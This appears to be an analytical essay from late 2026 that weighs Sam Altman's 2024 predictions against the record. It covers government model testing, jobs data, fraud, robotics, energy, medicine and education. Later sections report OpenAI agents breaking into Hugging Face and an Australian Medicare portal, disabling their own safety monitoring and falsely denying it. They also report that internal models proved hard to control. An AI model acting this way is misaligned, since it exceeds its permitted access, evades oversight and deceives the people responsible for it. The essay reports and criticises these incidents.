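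For a preview period, this was close to the kind of prior approval that Altman had called disastrous a year earlier. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reasonably calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'", since the government could threaten to impose export controls immediately.

Altman has spoken favourably of government review. He told Axios in September that the review of GPT-6 Astra had been a "productive process" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The review was voluntary, he said, "but we of course did it." He also thought that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

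Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes this to Politico, and neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute has usually tested models before their release, so if the report is right, American testing has partly displaced British testing instead of adding to it.

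### Is this like testing aircraft or medicines?

Manufacturers of aircraft and medicines must by law take part in the approval process. Testing happens before the product goes on sale, the standards are public, and the regulator can refuse approval. The manufacturer usually runs most of the tests itself, and the regulator decides what evidence is good enough. The table compares this process with federal testing of AI in December 2026.

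| Feature | Aircraft and medicines | Frontier models in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes | No, but companies face strong pressure to take part |
| Testing before sale | Yes | Yes, if the developer agrees, and mainly for hacking ability |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Not under Order 14409, though the government has used export law to restrict models |
| Published standards | Yes | No |

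Testing before release is the closest match, but it covers much less than Altman's comparison suggests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework for Order 14409 at the start of August, and that its tests are cybersecurity assessments. The FDA could not do its job by checking a new drug for only one kind of side effect. Similarly, a model that is poor at hacking might still give dangerous medical advice or deceive the people supervising it. The Congressional Research Service warned of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

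The power to refuse is harder to classify. The Commerce Department got two models taken offline, a stronger action than anything in the testing framework. But it acted after their release and used export law in a way that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Rozenshtein explained that the law is a poor fit because export controls can cover a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but users never receive these when they use it over the internet. It is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law was enough.

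If the Miami Herald's account is correct, the government also approved Fable 5 and then acted against it within days. A drug regulator can withdraw an approved medicine when new evidence appears, but it has established procedures for doing so. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thought a letter with no stated standard was probably not what Amodei had in mind.

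There are no published standards. The hacking tests are classified, and in August the White House did not disclose the framework, its metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By September it had no plans to publish the framework. Some secrecy is sensible, because attackers could learn from a detailed hacking test and developers could train their models to pass it. But these risks do not explain why the public cannot know what kind of result would count as too dangerous.

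The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, review the assessments. It also recommended that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes seem possible without revealing the test questions.

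Outside checks may come from a nonbinding accord that six companies, including OpenAI, signed with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor might look beyond hacking, which would fill a gap, but a company that hires its own auditor under a voluntary accord still faces much weaker oversight than a manufacturer that needs a regulator's approval.

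Altman's claim that skill at testing would make regulation easier to design remains largely untested. The government has more experience of testing than in 2024, but Congress has not passed the "basic framework" that he told Axios he had expected after his 2023 testimony. He thought Congress had not acted because people find it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. Good testing was supposed to help with this, but it can hardly do so while most of the people who would design or debate the rules cannot see the tests or the results.

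### Would OpenAI hold back a dangerous model?

Without a regulator that can block a model's release, the public depends heavily on the companies' own decisions. When Winfrey asked why people should trust him, Altman answered, in Notebookcheck's paraphrase, that OpenAI would be open about what its AI can do and would say when something did not meet its safety criteria and should not be released.

There is some evidence that OpenAI slows down for safety. Besides restricting work on Astra in August, it classified the model as its first with "critical" hacking ability, a level that it says requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. In September Altman told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*) that progress on alignment and safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on. Because this prediction is about OpenAI's own behaviour, Altman has more control over whether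 it comes true than over anything he said about government.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on conversations in November with more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing these models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

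This partly supports what Altman told Winfrey, because the models remained unreleased, though OpenAI may only have needed more time to prepare them. The report gives less support to his promise of openness, since the public learned how worried employees were from anonymous sources and not from an OpenAI announcement that a particular model had failed its criteria. Anthropic gave a clearer example of what Altman promised when it earlier warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held the model back from wide release. OpenAI also sets its own criteria and decides whether a model meets them, so its promise to follow them offers little protection if the criteria are weak.

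His answer also assumed that the danger begins when a model is released. Some of the people Mills interviewed favoured keeping the most capable models inside the companies, but Anthropic's spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI had already seen this when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

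## Jobs, misuse and the ten-year hope

When Winfrey asked Altman what kept him up at night, he named "the rate of change in the world, in the economy" rather than a dangerous model. He added that "we haven't seen it yet" but warned that this was no reason to be complacent, as Shibu reported. His worry can't be proved wrong, but "we haven't seen it yet" was a factual claim about September 2024, and the data from 2026 show how far it is still true.

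### The economy as a whole

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, almost the same as the 4.1% of September 2024, but this makes the job market look slightly better than it was. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought employers had run out of people to hire, which is the opposite of what mass replacement by AI would look like. But some of those who left may have given up looking for work, and the headline figures do not show why.

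Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports two estimates from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. They counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. They also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had grown by 319,000 jobs more than the usual trend since 2022. Lichtenberg rightly warns that the two figures are not comparable, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has created jobs on balance. The first covers only announced layoffs, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The second is an estimate of growth above a trend, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. A graphic designer who loses a job is also unlikely to find the next one in data-centre construction.

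Using its own model, Goldman estimated that in June AI was eliminating a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That is small in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Sarah Dong, one of the economists, wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

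Investment has changed much faster than employment. Goldman expects companies worldwide to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capital projects in 2026. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. If Altman's "rate of change" includes investment, people have certainly seen it by now. But he seems to have been thinking more of how people live and work, and only a quarter of American workplaces use AI so far.

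### Why employers' reasons are weak evidence

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510. AI's share therefore rose from about 5% to 21% while employers planned far fewer layoffs overall. More than half of the fall came from government, which had made enormous cuts in 2025, so the lower total does not show that AI was harmless. Still, AI's rising share can give a misleading impression of the total number of layoffs.

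The monthly figures are erratic. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October, and many more again in November, when consumer-goods makers and insurers joined the technology companies. The count depends heavily on when a few large companies announce cuts and how they explain them, so these swings don't track changes in what AI can do.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that there was also "some real displacement", as Fortune reported. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, thought some companies were using AI to excuse poor results caused by cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions. Altman is not neutral, because his company sells the product being blamed, but Gimbel has no such interest.

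Companies can also have a reason to say nothing about automation. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file a legal notice of mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in about a year, and none blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review. A company might be willing to tell shareholders about automation but not the state's labour department. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, pointed out that the state had not made clear what counts or whether companies must answer. California will require employers to give notice of AI-related mass layoffs from July 2027, which may produce better information.

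A company that cites AI as the reason for layoffs can be truthful and still mislead, because it may have dismissed people to pay for computing power, not because software could do their work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for many jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. In a survey that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February, nearly 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their companies in the previous three years.

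### Young workers

Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing occupations that differ in how much of their work AI could do. The most detailed study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups, ranked by exposure to AI.

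Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so layoff counts miss most of the change.

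The pattern suggests AI is at least part of the cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists the worker. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains after excluding technology companies. But the researchers do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

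*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, also reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs at a faster rate.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed did not change this result. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment in a 14 October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as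 Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results are compatible. A graduate who cannot get work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data but is not unemployed. A gap that widens by a few percentage points a year also would not cause a sudden jump in one summer. Most likely, some occupations have become harder for young people to enter, partly because of AI, but this has not yet raised unemployment among graduates in general.

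Altman expected older workers to struggle more than young ones. In August 2025 he said that if he were graduating then, he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", and that he worried more about a 62-year-old who does not want to retrain (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*). So far, though, the youngest workers have had the most trouble. Altman may still be right that they adapt best, but adapting is harder for those who can't find a first job.

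### Gates's warning about jobs

Bill Gates was more specific about employment than Altman. Disney Entertainment Television announced before the broadcast that he would warn of the "once-in-a-century type of impact" AI might have on the job market. Nothing in the 2026 data is on that scale. Gates has since written, in a passage that Fairlie and Wu quote, that he is "especially worried about young people" because there will be fewer entry-level openings. This narrower concern fits the payroll evidence well.

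AI could still have a larger effect on jobs, and quickly. Goldman's Joseph Briggs forecast in October that AI could displace one in eleven workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs found companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. If they do so again, many layoffs could come at once after several quiet years, and low unemployment now is a poor guide to how bad that would be. This is a good reason to take Altman's warning about complacency seriously. In February he also said he expected the effect of AI doing jobs to "begin to be palpable" in the next few years, a prediction that is easier to check than his warning.

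### Misuse by people

Altman said that AI "will be misused, like every other technology before it". It already had been, as the special's segments on voice cloning and blackmail showed. The prediction is also too general to be proved wrong, because it would be true whether AI caused a few thousand frauds or a few million.

Altman gave a more informative warning in the summer of 2025, when he told an audience at the Federal Reserve that a "fraud crisis" was close because software could imitate people's voices. Some cybersecurity experts replied that the crisis had already arrived. Its size is hard to measure because someone who sends money to a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned.

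Fraud is easier to measure where a company can examine every file. The music-streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 as many as 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload music and have computers play it over and over to collect royalties. Altman's comparison with earlier technologies works well here, because people committed this fraud before AI, and AI has made it cheaper by supplying the music at almost no cost.

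### Harm that nobody intended

Misuse requires a person who intends to do wrong. Altman's reported remarks do not cover users who are harmed during ordinary use of a chatbot, or AI systems that do things their developers never wanted.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. A court may reject the allegations. But a teenager who confides in a chatbot, or a patient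 who believes its advice, is using it much as its maker would expect. If the states are right, the fault lies in the product and in how OpenAI described it, and calling the harm misuse would wrongly blame the users.

Altman's comparison fits AI agents even less well. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

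OpenAI described two further cases on 20 October. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were trying too hard to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Refusing to help criminals, the usual defence against misuse, does not prevent such cases, because no criminal is involved. They also differ from car deaths caused by driver misuse or brake failure, because the agents took actions that nobody had asked for.

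Altman's language has changed since he spoke to Winfrey. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that a great deal of care was warranted. He also said that things had gone better so far than people had expected. "Unknown waters" describes the agent incidents better than "like every other technology before it", and is much less reassuring.

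### The ten-year hope

Winfrey also asked where AI would take the world in the next decade. Altman hoped that in ten years everyone would be "limited by what we can imagine", with AI that "can help us figure out anything" and "abundant energy". In his example, AI would help someone work out what their dream home looks like, then invent robots to build it. The ten years run until September 2034, so it is only possible to say which way things are moving.

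AI has made the most progress on the first part of the hope. In 2024 it could already draw floor plans and produce pictures of a house from a written description, as Shibu noted, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Helping people to "figure out anything" would take much more than this, but AI is clearly moving in that direction.

Robots are further behind. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

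Building a house involves thousands of steps. A robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time, and could not correct its mistakes, would get through fifty steps in a row only about 13% of the time. A building site is also much less predictable than a production line. Some machines avoid the difficulty by doing one job, such as the 3D printers used for a development of homes in Texas that was nearly complete when the special aired. AI has caused a big construction boom in data centres, but for now people are doing the building.

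Energy trends are less helpful, because AI has so far used much more energy without making it abundant. The International Energy Agency's outlook of November 2026 projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment and chip components are holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and some will never be built. Demand on this scale could eventually pay for a great deal of new supply, or AI might help to invent cheaper sources.

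### Medicine and schools

Altman also believed AI would solve many problems in health and education in ways people could not yet imagine, according to Book and Film Globe. Gates shared his optimism about both, and expected AI to be the most important technology of his lifetime, surpassing the personal computer, the phone and the internet.

The evidence on medicine is encouraging. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. Such cases are unusual and would normally go to specialists. The results on more typical emergency cases are more relevant to most patients, and there the system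 was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Microsoft, which called its account of the work *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), has an obvious interest in the result. Simulated patients also cannot forget a symptom out of fear or miss a test. The study is good evidence that AI can diagnose, but it does not show that patients will live longer.

The revolution in education that Gates and Altman expected is much less certain. A Stanford review in November 2026 found 1,686 papers on AI and learning, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently, as Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). The same chatbot can do both, and a tired student with homework due has a strong incentive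 to let it do the work. In September the two largest school districts in the United States restricted student use for the time being. New York City banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.
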